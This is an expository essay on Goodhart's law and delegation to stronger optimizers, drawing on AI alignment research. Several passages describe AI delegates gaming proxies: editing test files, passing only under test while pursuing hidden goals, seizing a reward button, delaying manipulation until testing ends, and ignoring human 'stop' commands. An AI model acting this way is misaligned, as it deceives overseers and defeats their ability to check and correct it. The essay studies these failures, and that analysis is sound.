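# How the four kinds of Goodhart failure worsen when a stronger optimizer pursues your proxy

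## Handing a goal to an agent that optimizes better than you do

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with whatever it measures once someone uses it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a comment on monetary policy, and writers on education, accounting and machine learning have since adopted it. The problem is especially serious when one agent, the principal, delegates a goal that it cannot state exactly. The principal chooses a measure to stand in for the goal, and a second agent, the delegate, works to raise that measure. The delegate is better at raising the measure than the principal is at judging the result.

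### Goodhart's remark

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a boom and bust in property explain some of this, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extensive in the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The more common wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997.

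Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In his account, people given a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set it may overlook the manipulation so they can claim success. But a measure can also diverge from its goal when nobody is manipulating it, so a principal looking for a remedy needs to know which kind of failure it faces.

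### The delegation problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes delegation as a special kind of principal-agent problem. The principal seems to have all the power because it decides exactly what the delegate will be like, but the delegate's far greater intelligence seems to shift power back to the delegate. The survey's examples include a person building an AI system, an agent relying on its own future self, and an AI system building a successor smarter than itself. It offers royal succession as a human parallel.

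They find that delegation is difficult for two reasons. First, a principal may not understand its own goal well enough to write it out in detail, so whatever it hands over will be a substitute. Second, the principal delegates to avoid doing all the work itself, so the delegate needs room to learn things the principal does not know and to act on them. The principal therefore cannot use the most obvious safeguard, working out in advance what the delegate will do and approving it.

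The principal can't foresee the delegate's actions, so it needs other grounds for trusting the delegate to apply its intelligence to the right goal. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection. A traveller does something similar when planning a route through a new city and leaving the individual steps for later. Standard Bayesian decision theory handles this badly because it assumes an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that the delegate will act rationally is the same as knowing what it will do. The formal results so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as stopping once a threshold of acceptability is reached.

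Even a well-meaning delegate faces difficulties. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the web version of the same argument, compares it to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as having goals, or may want things that make sense only within a mistaken picture of the world. The adult may also notice that choosing the right questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. This is a problem for a principal who hopes to supervise by giving or withholding approval, because approval becomes another measure the delegate can influence. Demski and Garrabrant see malice as only part of the problem, since nobody yet knows how to define its absence.

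### Goal, proxy, error and optimization power

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides the notation used here. The goal, G, assigns each possible state of a system a number for how good it really is. The proxy, M, assigns each state a number that someone can observe. A decision-maker who does not know enough to act on G acts on M, for instance by allowing only states where M is at least some threshold c. The error is X = M − G, so a state can score well because G is high, because X is high, or both, and raising c does not distinguish between these cases.

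Optimization power is how far an agent can push the proxy above what an unselected option would score. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring it in bits. If the outcomes an agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved make up a fraction p of all possible outcomes, its optimization power is log₂(1/p). Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes gives log₂(8/2), or 2 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20.

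*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so an outcome slightly better than the next one down gets as many bits as one that is vastly better. The count also depends on a default distribution, an assumption about what would have happened without the agent, which somebody has to supply. When you delegate, the measure counts bits by the delegate's ranking, so a delegate that ranks states by M can exert 20 bits of optimization without changing G.

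### Four ways for the proxy to fail

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant separated four mechanisms and illustrated each with height and basketball.

- Regressional failure: choosing by the proxy means choosing partly for its error. Height does help in basketball, but the best player in Garrabrant's example is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.
- Extremal failure: states with extreme scores may be very unlike the ordinary states where people observed proxy and goal going together. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
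- Causal failure: proxy and goal may be correlated without the proxy producing the goal, so that forcing up the first does nothing for the second. Garrabrant turns the example round here, with someone who wants to be taller, sees that height goes with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball.
- Adversarial failure: optimizing a proxy gives agents with other goals a reason to make those goals coincide with high scores. Aspiring professionals may simply lie about their height.

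Demski and Garrabrant add that the four tend, roughly, to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization power rises.

### An invented example: programs and their tests

Suppose a company wants a program that processes its customers' orders correctly. The company cannot check every future order, so it writes 200 tests, each of which runs the program on a sample order and compares the output with the expected answer. G is the share of real orders that the program gets right, and M is the share of tests it passes. A program that passes 95% of the tests and gets 85% of real orders right has an error of ten percentage points. The company is the principal, and its delegate is an AI system that programs better than anyone on the staff. The AI system writes many candidate programs and submits the one that passes the most tests.

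In the regressional case, some of the tests are noisy, so a program can pass or fail them by luck, for example because they depend on timing. When many candidates are about equally good, the top scorer will usually be a lucky one, and the company will see it do somewhat worse in service than it did in testing.

Other programs work only on the tested inputs. Among the programs that the company's staff have written, those that pass more tests have tended to get more orders right. But a program that stores the 200 expected answers and looks them up passes every test and fails on almost any order outside the suite. This is a form of extremal failure known in machine learning as overfitting, and Garrabrant classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal.

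If the delegate has write access to the test files, it can also replace the expected answers with its program's output. This failure is causal because the edit raises M to 100% without changing G.

Finally, a program may behave well only under test. It might recognize the sample orders by their made-up customer names, process those correctly, and pursue a different goal once it is handling real orders. Like the lookup table, it would score perfectly and still fail the company. A fresh batch of tests would expose the lookup table, but not a program that can tell tests from real orders. The failure is adversarial because the program behaves well to get through the company's selection process. Garrabrant's *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* gives a simpler, related example in which a firm rewards a programmer for lines of code, and the programmer writes a script that generates useless ones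 so he can slack off.

### Evidence or target

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection, choosing among existing states by their scores, from intervention, acting to change the score. Regressional and extremal failure need only selection, but causal failure needs intervention. Garrabrant identifies causal failure by whether it goes away when one merely samples a state with a high proxy value. Picking one of several algorithms by its performance on test inputs avoids causal failure because picking an algorithm doesn't change how it performs. Rewriting the test files is an intervention, and it can raise the score without improving the algorithm.

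"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018) describes a single "regulator" who has the goal, chooses the metric and acts on it. Other agents appear only in the adversarial case, in models of Campbell's law and the cobra effect. In one of the paper's causal examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which ruins the grades as a measure of learning. A footnote limits this example to a teacher who is the regulator and places the case of a teacher who answers to someone else in the adversarial part of the paper.

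Delegation makes that footnote important. A regulator that doctors its own measure has made a mistake by its own standards, because it wanted G and got only M. When one agent holds the goal and another does the optimizing, the same act may not be a mistake for the delegate, depending on what it wants. A delegate that treats the proxy as evidence wants the goal and uses the score as information about it. A delegate that treats the proxy as a target wants a high score, whatever happens to the goal. Suppose the company's delegate discovers that one of the 200 expected answers is wrong. The first kind reports the bad test and writes a program that handles real orders correctly. The second kind writes a program that reproduces the wrong answer, or edits the file if that is easier.

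Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, to illustrate the contrast. If its programmers rewarded it by pressing a button whenever it did something they liked, AIXI would put its intelligence into seizing the button, because controlling the reward is worth more to it than working out what the programmers want. Putting the button in a defended box does not help as long as the agent wants the box's output. Daniel Dewey proposed a different design, the observation-utility maximizer, which uses its current utility function to evaluate the predicted outcome of each plan. A plan to tamper with that function scores badly under the current one. Demski and Garrabrant report that the button-seizing problem "vanishes" under this change. The agent still needs a utility function, which Dewey would have it learn over time, starting from a prior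 that humans specify.

This is real progress, but it removes only part of the difficulty and shifts the rest to how value is defined. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why by distinguishing what people truly value (V), the formal definition of value that the delegate is told to estimate (T), and the delegate's current estimate (U). As the delegate learns, U converges on T, and errors from ignorance disappear. Any gap between T and V remains, and the delegate's full optimization power now acts on it.

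Yudkowsky describes an AI whose T defines human values by reference to human brains. While it knows little about brains, it treats what people say as informative and heeds their warnings. Later it scans a brain in detail, which settles its uncertainty, and it finds that feeding people heroin maximizes T. It now learns nothing it needs from someone shouting "stop!" Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a delegate correctly locates value in human preferences and then gives people a drug that makes their preferences easy to satisfy. In both cases the delegate starts by treating human behaviour as evidence and ends up optimizing the rule it uses to interpret that evidence.

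A principal also can't just choose which kind of delegate to have. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a developer's stated objective is only a proxy for the developer's intent, and that training may produce a system that does not exactly pursue even the stated objective. A developer can write "the tests are only a guide" into the instructions and still get a delegate whose goal is to pass them.

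### Realizability

A delegate that treats the proxy as evidence needs hypotheses about what the goal might be and how the proxy relates to it. Realizability is the assumption that the true state of the world is among the hypotheses an agent considers. Demski and Garrabrant argue that no agent inside the world can take this for granted, because it is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. Even without realizability, a Bayesian learner's predictions will trail those of its best hypothesis by no more than a fixed amount, but its beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may get causes wrong. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, by Demski, applies the point to goals. If every candidate goal is somewhat wrong, a weighted mixture of them is also somewhat wrong, and hard optimization should make it fail in much the same way. One reply in the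 discussion under that essay is to define the goal as whatever a specified procedure constructs from human preferences, so that the right answer is among the candidates by definition. Demski agrees that adding such information helps but doubts that it settles the matter, partly because people may not have an exact utility function for any procedure to find.

### What extra capability adds

A stronger agent searches more options. Yudkowsky notes that the average error in the winning option grows with the number of options considered, and that a wider search finds smaller loopholes. This happens even if the agent has no ill will, because upward errors are concentrated among very high scores. But more search does not necessarily make the outcome worse by the goal. Yudkowsky concedes that if proxy and goal are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, the option with the highest proxy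 value is still the best available choice and probably a very good one.

The delegate also reaches unfamiliar states. The *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, observes that optimal actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value. The company has seen how test scores relate to real orders only for programs its staff wrote, and the delegate's best-scoring program may resemble none of them.

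Third, a stronger optimizer has more ways to intervene. A system that can only submit program text cannot change the test files, but one that can find the files, work out the permissions and edit them can get a perfect score whatever its program does.

The last addition is a better model of the principal. Whether this is good for the company depends on the delegate's attitude to the proxy. A delegate that wants the goal will use the model to work out what the company meant by "correct", while one that wants the score can use it to work out what the company will check. Garrabrant suggests that keeping a metric secret may protect it from ordinary people, but thinks this unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary. Demski and Garrabrant add that an adversary has reason to delay its manipulation until testing is over. During testing, the company would therefore see the same results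 from such a program as from an honest one.

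## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for error along with value

Regressional failure is the selection of lucky errors along with real value. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four kinds, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes it as the most benign and the hardest to avoid. If the errors are normally distributed, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of the failure and show how it changes as the delegate becomes stronger.

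### How much of a high score is error

Suppose an option's score is M = G + X, where G is its true value, X is the error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. We measure all three relative to their averages, so an average option has a value, error and score of zero. The principal sees an option with score m and wants to know its true value.

Split the goal into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, G = kM + R, and choose k so that R is uncorrelated with M. This requires k = Cov(G, M)/Var(M). Because G and X are independent, Cov(G, M) equals Var(G), and Var(M) equals Var(G) + Var(X). G and M are jointly normal, so a remainder that is uncorrelated with M is also independent of it. The score therefore carries no information about R, whose average is zero, and

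E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in value. When value and error both have variance 1, the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 4 has, on average, a value of 2 and an error of 2.

Now let the delegate draw N options at random and keep the one with the highest score. With both variances at 1, the averages are:

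| Options searched | Score of the winner | Value of the winner | Value of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A principal who takes the score at face value overestimates the chosen option's value by 1.77 when the delegate searches 100 options and by 3.44 when it searches a million. The error roughly doubles, but so does the value of what the principal gets. At every size of search, the winner is worth about 71% as much as the truly best option, and that percentage is the correlation between M and G. Because a stronger delegate still finds a better option, *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value when regressional failure is the only problem.

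The gains also slow down. Picking the best of 100 takes about 6.6 bits of optimization and picking the best of a million takes about 20, but tripling the bits only roughly doubles the score.

In the company's case, suppose the delegate's candidate programs get 85% of real orders right on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and flaky tests add error with the same standard deviation to their scores. The best-scoring of 100 programs will pass about 92% of the tests and get about 88.5% of real orders right. The best-scoring of a million will pass nearly 99% and get about 92% right. A manager who expected 99% will be disappointed, even though this program is better than the one chosen from 100.

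These results depend on the normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), find only "a very weak Goodhart's law" for normal errors and a much stronger one for some errors with heavier tails.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines analyses that estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who believes it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 such alternatives, the disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the errors, according to a textbook passage that Luke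 Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

The winning alternative's estimate tends to be too high, even when every estimate is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for one fixed alternative, but here the errors help decide which alternative wins. Let B be the alternative that really is best. The winning estimate is at least as high as B's estimate, which is right on average, so the winning estimate must average at least B's true value. The winner itself can't be worth more than B. The winning estimate is therefore too high on average whenever errors have any chance of changing which alternative wins. It can be too high even when B wins, because B is more likely to win when its own estimate is too high.

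Real differences between the alternatives weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three alternatives whose true values are a distance Δ apart. When Δ is 1, the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper reported 0.22). When Δ is 3, the analyst picks the best 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. So the closer a delegate's candidate programs are in quality, the more the delegate selects for luck rather than quality.

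Andrew Gelman, a statistician who published on the same problem in 2007, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer's mistake is in estimating how well things will go, not in its decisions. His version concerns a decision tree, in which someone makes many small choices and adds up the expected results, so the overestimates accumulate. In a choice between two equally good options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, the winner looks 0.56 better than it is. If the values add up, a plan built from 100 such choices looks about 56 better than it is, because the errors all lean the same way and do not cancel.

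Auctions show a similar effect called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects some of the evidence. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders earned part of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money, which fits the idea that the winner's error grows with the number of bidders. The auction evidence is less clear-cut than the algebra, though, because bidders can allow for the curse by bidding below their estimates, and pride may push some of them to bid higher.

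### Better proxies and second proxies

The most direct remedy is a proxy with less error. If Var(G) is 1 and Var(X) is 4, the top-scoring option out of a million is worth about 2.17. If Var(X) is only 1/4, the top-scoring option out of 100 is worth 2.24. The better proxy helps more than a search ten thousand times as large, which gives a principal who can either improve the tests or search more options a strong reason to improve the tests.

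A second proxy with an independent error can also help estimate the value of whatever the first one selects, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside some of their data for testing. The winner was selected partly for a lucky error on the first proxy, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second. In the example with both variances at 1, the best of 100 will average 3.55 on the first proxy and 1.77 on the second, and 1.77 is also its average true value.

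The principal could instead average the two proxies and choose by the average. This halves the variance of the error and raises the value of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.05, but it leaves no independent check on the winner, since selection now favors lucky errors on both measures. The second test also gradually stops being an independent check if the principal keeps sending new winners to it until one does well. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, likewise distinguishes estimating a winner's value from choosing the best option, and finds that the right correction depends on the aim.

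Independence is hard to secure. Two test suites written by the same staff from the same misunderstanding of the order system will share many errors. A program whose score on the first suite was inflated by luck would then get an inflated score on the second, and the check would wrongly confirm the first result.

### Correcting the score with Bayes' rule

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values set before seeing any estimates, and adds a model of how accurate the estimates are. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two into a revised expectation for each alternative, and ranks the alternatives by these expectations.

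This works because the revised figures are right on average given the estimates, which the decision-maker knows, whereas the original estimates are right on average given the true values, which the decision-maker doesn't know. Choosing the highest revised figure introduces no new bias, since each figure already allows for the likelihood that a high estimate contains a favourable error.

If every option has the same normal error and the same prior, the correction multiplies each score by the same fraction. A score of 3.55 becomes a forecast of 1.77, but the ranking doesn't change, so the principal makes the same choice with a better idea of what to expect.

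When some scores are less reliable than others, error can change which option gets chosen. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay offers ten boxes of gold coins. One is labeled 50, with no error. Each of the other nine is labeled with its true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine, so anyone who picked the box labeled 60 got 45 coins instead of a certain 50.

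Bayes' rule would have avoided the mistake with some priors but not others. The dice add an error with a standard deviation of about 8. If you believe that such boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 4, you should expect a box labeled 60 to hold about 48 coins, so you should take the 50. If you believe the standard deviation of the coin counts is 8, you should expect about 52.5 and take the noisy box.

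*Robust Delegation*, from MIRI, has a more extreme case. The goal y is normal with variance 1, and the proxy x is either y + 10 or y − 10, with equal odds. An option that scores 10.3 is worth either 0.3 or 20.3, and a normal quantity with variance 1 practically never reaches 20.3, so the option is worth 0.3. Likewise, an option that scores −7.8 is worth 2.2. Someone who applies Bayes' rule therefore takes the second option, even though the first has the higher raw score and would be chosen on that basis.

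With two options, choosing by raw score yields an average value of 0.28, and the Bayesian choice yields 0.56. With 100 options the gap is smaller, 2.25 against 2.51, because choosing by raw score still selects the best of the roughly fifty options that gained 10 from error. But the chosen option's raw score then overstates its value by 10. The Bayesian correction improves the choice only because it uses the exact form of the error. The formula for normal errors would divide every score by 101 and leave them in the same order.

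### Demski's retraction

*Robust Delegation* originally presented regressional failure as the easiest of the four to beat, since one could "just use Bayes", but it also listed two problems. The calculation is often intractable, meaning that no computer could finish it in a reasonable time, and the answer can be trusted only if realizability holds. Both problems arise when a learning system picks a hypothesis that fits its data. The system usually can't compute how badly the hypothesis should be expected to do on new data, and even if it could, the estimate would be reliable only if the system's prior matched the world.

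In June 2019, Demski withdrew the claim. He wrote in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayes' rule "doesn't even beat regressional Goodhart fully". In the proof that a Bayesian is never predictably disappointed, "predictably" means predictably by the Bayesian's own probabilities. If the prior is wrong, an outsider may see that the estimates are repeatedly too high, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever correct them.

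In the normal example, suppose both variances are 1 but the principal has the wrong prior and believes that Var(X) is only 1/4. It will multiply scores by 0.8 when it should halve them. For the best of 100 options it will forecast 2.84 and get 1.77, and for the best of a million it will forecast 5.50 and get 3.44. The options keep the same ranking, but the principal is disappointed again, and the gap between forecast and result again roughly doubles with the larger search. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law, because the agent is now maximizing an approximation of the correct Bayesian estimate, and that approximation is itself a proxy. The team doubts that adding another layer of uncertainty about the approximation would help, because an agent able to describe its doubts better should have done so from the start.

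The same difficulty arises in online experiments at Meta, where researchers use one set of data both to pick a treatment and to measure its effect. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is arguably most sensitive to the prior in this situation. To reduce that sensitivity, they adjust the correction separately for each experiment.

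Demski thinks calibration addresses regressional failure better. A calibrated learner compares its past estimates with what happened and corrects any consistent gap. In his example, options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. The learner lowers those estimates, and options it had rated around 0.989 then rank highest. Calibration doesn't require the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses, but it does require records of similar cases, which are scarcest for extreme scores.

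### Armstrong's case for uncertainty about the goal

Demski was answering the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that an agent can avoid Goodhart problems by maximizing expected value over many possible goals, if its uncertainty includes everything its designers know. Armstrong's argument covers much more than regressional failure, but it relies on the same Bayesian correction.

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong imagines an agent with a budget to spend on variables that people may care about. They care about five particular variables and 100 of another 1,000. An agent that knows only about the five spends everything on them. A second agent also knows that 100 of the others matter, but not which, and is told to maximize the average of the variables that matter. It spends something on most of the others but neglects a few "stiff" variables that take 40 times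 as much of the budget to raise.

Armstrong then tells the agent that the outcome is only as good as the worst of the variables people care about. Once there are about 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, and the agent looks after all 1,005. The agent chooses the same way throughout, but Armstrong has given it more of what the designers already knew. He grants that somebody still has to supply the list of 1,000.

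Demski's objection is that an average over goals need not protect the right one. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 40%, and the rival goals, with a combined weight of 60%, are all best served by a plan that achieves nothing for the true goal. If each plan scores 1 on the goals it serves best and 0 on the others, the bad plan averages 0.6 and the good one 0.4. In the worst case, then, the average is sure to protect the true goal only if that goal has more than half the weight. Armstrong replied that this holds only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If a goal's score falls steeply when something essential is lost, sacrificing that goal also lowers the average steeply, so maximising the average will tend to protect it. Demski agreed that some further assumption of this kind is necessary, but preferred to base it on how the agent learns its candidate goals, since goals that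 all fit the same evidence should overlap.

Armstrong developed his side in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). In his example, a robot thinks people are slightly more likely to want it in the left square than in the right one, so it stays on the left forever. Armstrong argues that someone with either goal would have accepted this policy before learning which goal the robot would consider more likely, even though the result looks like a Goodhart failure. It seems wrong because we suspect that each additional stretch of time in one square is worth less. If we tell the robot this, it keeps returning to both squares.

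Armstrong concludes that a Bayesian mixture is reasonably safe under four conditions. The agent must use the whole mixture, not just the likeliest goal. The candidate goals must be on comparable scales, and they must include any diminishing returns. The ideal goal must be among the candidates and must not start with an unfairly low probability. He considers this last condition the hardest to meet, because simple proxies leave out important features and a learner that prefers simple hypotheses will rank the true goal below them. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he still defends mixtures against more cautious rules, arguing that any good reason for caution can be included in the mixture. But he says Goodhart problems will remain whenever key variables are missing.

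Armstrong and Demski both accept that an agent with the right uncertainty would do as well as anyone could. Armstrong's hardest condition is close to the realizability assumption that Demski distrusts, and neither offers a way to check that it holds. Demski says he could perhaps accept Armstrong's conclusion if it were limited to regressional failure and if a proper account of uncertainty included calibration.

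### When the delegate wants the score

All these corrections matter only to someone who wants to know G. A delegate that treats the proxy as evidence of G will make them itself, and a more capable one will probably make them better, since it can learn more about where the errors come from. But a delegate that treats the proxy as a target has no reason to make them, because it values a point gained through luck as much as one gained through quality. In that case, the principal has to make the corrections.

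Sometimes the principal can easily correct for the error after the fact. When value and error are normally distributed with equal variance, it can halve the winning score, however many options the delegate tried. In the plus-or-minus-10 case, correcting the score afterward is too late. The principal can work out that the option scoring 10.3 is worth only 0.3, but the delegate has already discarded the one worth 2.2.

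Halving the score also relies on the delegate searching through different programs. Suppose it instead runs one average program through the flaky tests 100 times and reports the best score. As in Smith and Winkler's illustration, every option is worth the same. With both variances at 1, the best run scores about 2.51, so the principal expects a value of 1.25, but the program is worth zero. After a million runs, the principal would expect 2.43 and still get zero, because more search adds only error. A second proxy does better here than Bayes' rule applied to the wrong model, because one fresh run of the tests, which the delegate can't repeat, would show that the program is average.

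The principal could also build the correction into the target by rewarding the delegate for the Bayesian estimate of G instead of the raw score. A delegate that wants the highest target will then pick the option worth 2.2 in the plus-or-minus-10 case, even if it doesn't care about the goal. But the principal, which is less capable than the delegate, has to do the modelling in advance. Any mistake in its prior becomes part of the target, and a strong delegate may find plans that score well because of the mistake, which leads to extremal failure.

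### Is it Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post replying to Garrabrant, would reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond the irreducible error that comes with any imperfect correlation, which would exclude regressional Goodhart. It argues that the basketball example shows only that an imperfect measure gives imperfect results, which everyone already knew. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height remains as good a guide among the very tall as it was before, and no regularity has collapsed.

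This is fair as history. Goodhart was describing regularities that broke down under a policy, and Garrabrant himself names adversarial failure as the main mechanism behind the original law. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what the earlier authors discussed.

Statistically, the objection is only half right. In the example with both variances at 1, an extra point of score corresponds to half a point more value on average, among the top-scoring options as well as ordinary ones. But the correlation between score and value falls from 0.71 over all options to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because those options have similar scores and the proxy doesn't capture most of the remaining difference in value. The proxy is therefore a much poorer guide for choosing among these options than among the whole field. The post mentions this fall in correlation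 but expresses doubt that Garrabrant meant it. It also acknowledges that people may be surprised by how far the best option by one measure can differ from the best by another, even when the two measures are highly correlated, and that a definition based on this surprise could be sensible.

The category is also worth keeping for a practical reason. Every imperfect proxy produces some shortfall between score and value, and a principal who ignores this will suspect cheating each time a delegate's work disappoints. If past experience implies that a program scoring 92% should get about 88.5% of real orders right, a result of 88% is ordinary bad luck, but a result of 60% means something else has gone wrong.

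## When rare large errors cancel the gains from selection

Garrabrant considers regressional failure the most benign of the four kinds. That holds when errors are normally distributed, but if errors don't become rare quickly enough as they get larger, a wider search eventually returns options no better than a random draw, even though their scores keep rising.

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail. An error X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t, where P(X > x) is the chance that the error exceeds x. This means that the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential errors have light tails, while log-normal and power-law errors have heavy ones. Under the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³, an error twice as large is only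 eight times as rare.

The most likely explanation for a very high score depends on the tails of the value and error distributions. Suppose value and error follow the same distribution and add up to 10. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10. If both are exponential, the two combinations are equally likely. If both have a density proportional to 1/(1 + x)⁴, a value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 115 times as likely as the even split. So under heavy tails, a very high score usually comes from either a large value or a large error, not both. When the error has a heavier tail than the value, a very high score almost always comes from a large error.

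In an invented example, half of a company's candidate programs are sound and worth 1, and the other half are useless and worth 0. Each program's score is its worth plus an independent error, and the delegate keeps only the top scorers. The table gives the percentage of sound programs among those it keeps, for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

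| Programs kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 69% | 73% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| Top 0.01% | 99% | 73% | 53% |
| Top one in a million | 99.5% | 73% | 51% |

The three proxies' errors have similar standard deviations. If the company checked only the top half, it would conclude that the power-law proxy was the best of the three. But when the company selects the top one in a million, that proxy does barely better than chance.

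In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. They prove that if an answer's true value is bounded and the score's error is independent of it, the effect of increasing N depends on how the errors are distributed. The selected answer's true value approaches the maximum if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if they have exponential tails, and falls back to the average for an answer picked at random if they are heavy-tailed.

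### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* instead measures the damage by how well proxy and goal correlate within the top fraction α of options by score, as α shrinks. The paper calls it weak Goodhart when the correlation falls to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong Goodhart when the correlation turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

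When goal and error are both normal, the correlation does go to zero as the selected fraction α shrinks, but extremely slowly. For very small α it is roughly 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. They estimate that the proxy remains useful as long as α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). A proxy whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 would therefore remain useful until selection is stricter than about one option in 50 billion.

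When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold, and the expected value of the goal stays flat. If the error follows a power law instead, the correlation turns negative. In the table's power law, errors above 10 average 15, and errors above 9 average 13.5. A useless program needs an error of at least 10 to score 10, so the useless programs that reach 10 have an average score of 15. A sound program needs an error of only 9, so the sound programs that reach 10 have an average score of 14.5. Among programs that score above 10, a higher score is therefore evidence of a worse program. In the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse, the correlation can fall to about −1/2 and then return to zero, by which point the gains from selection are gone.

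Selection can still pay off despite rare large errors if the goal is heavy-tailed too. If goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among the top options approaches 1, because a huge score then usually comes from a huge value. The log-normal case is less clear. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results suggest that value rises, falls and rises again as selection tightens, but they could not prove this and doubt their computation's precision. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers log-normal errors and implies that any second rise is temporary.

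El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case that the fraction selected should be no smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all options. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction the rule allows is about the top 49%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. The error must follow a power law and be independent of the goal, and the goal must be bounded. The theorem behind the rule also applies in the limit of very small errors, and a correlation of 0.9 is some way from that limit. In one of the paper's examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, harm would begin at about one option in 256 according to the rule, but it actually begins at about one in four million. The rule is best read as a warning that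 a high correlation does not justify hard selection unless the principal also knows something about the tail.

### Conditioning on a high score

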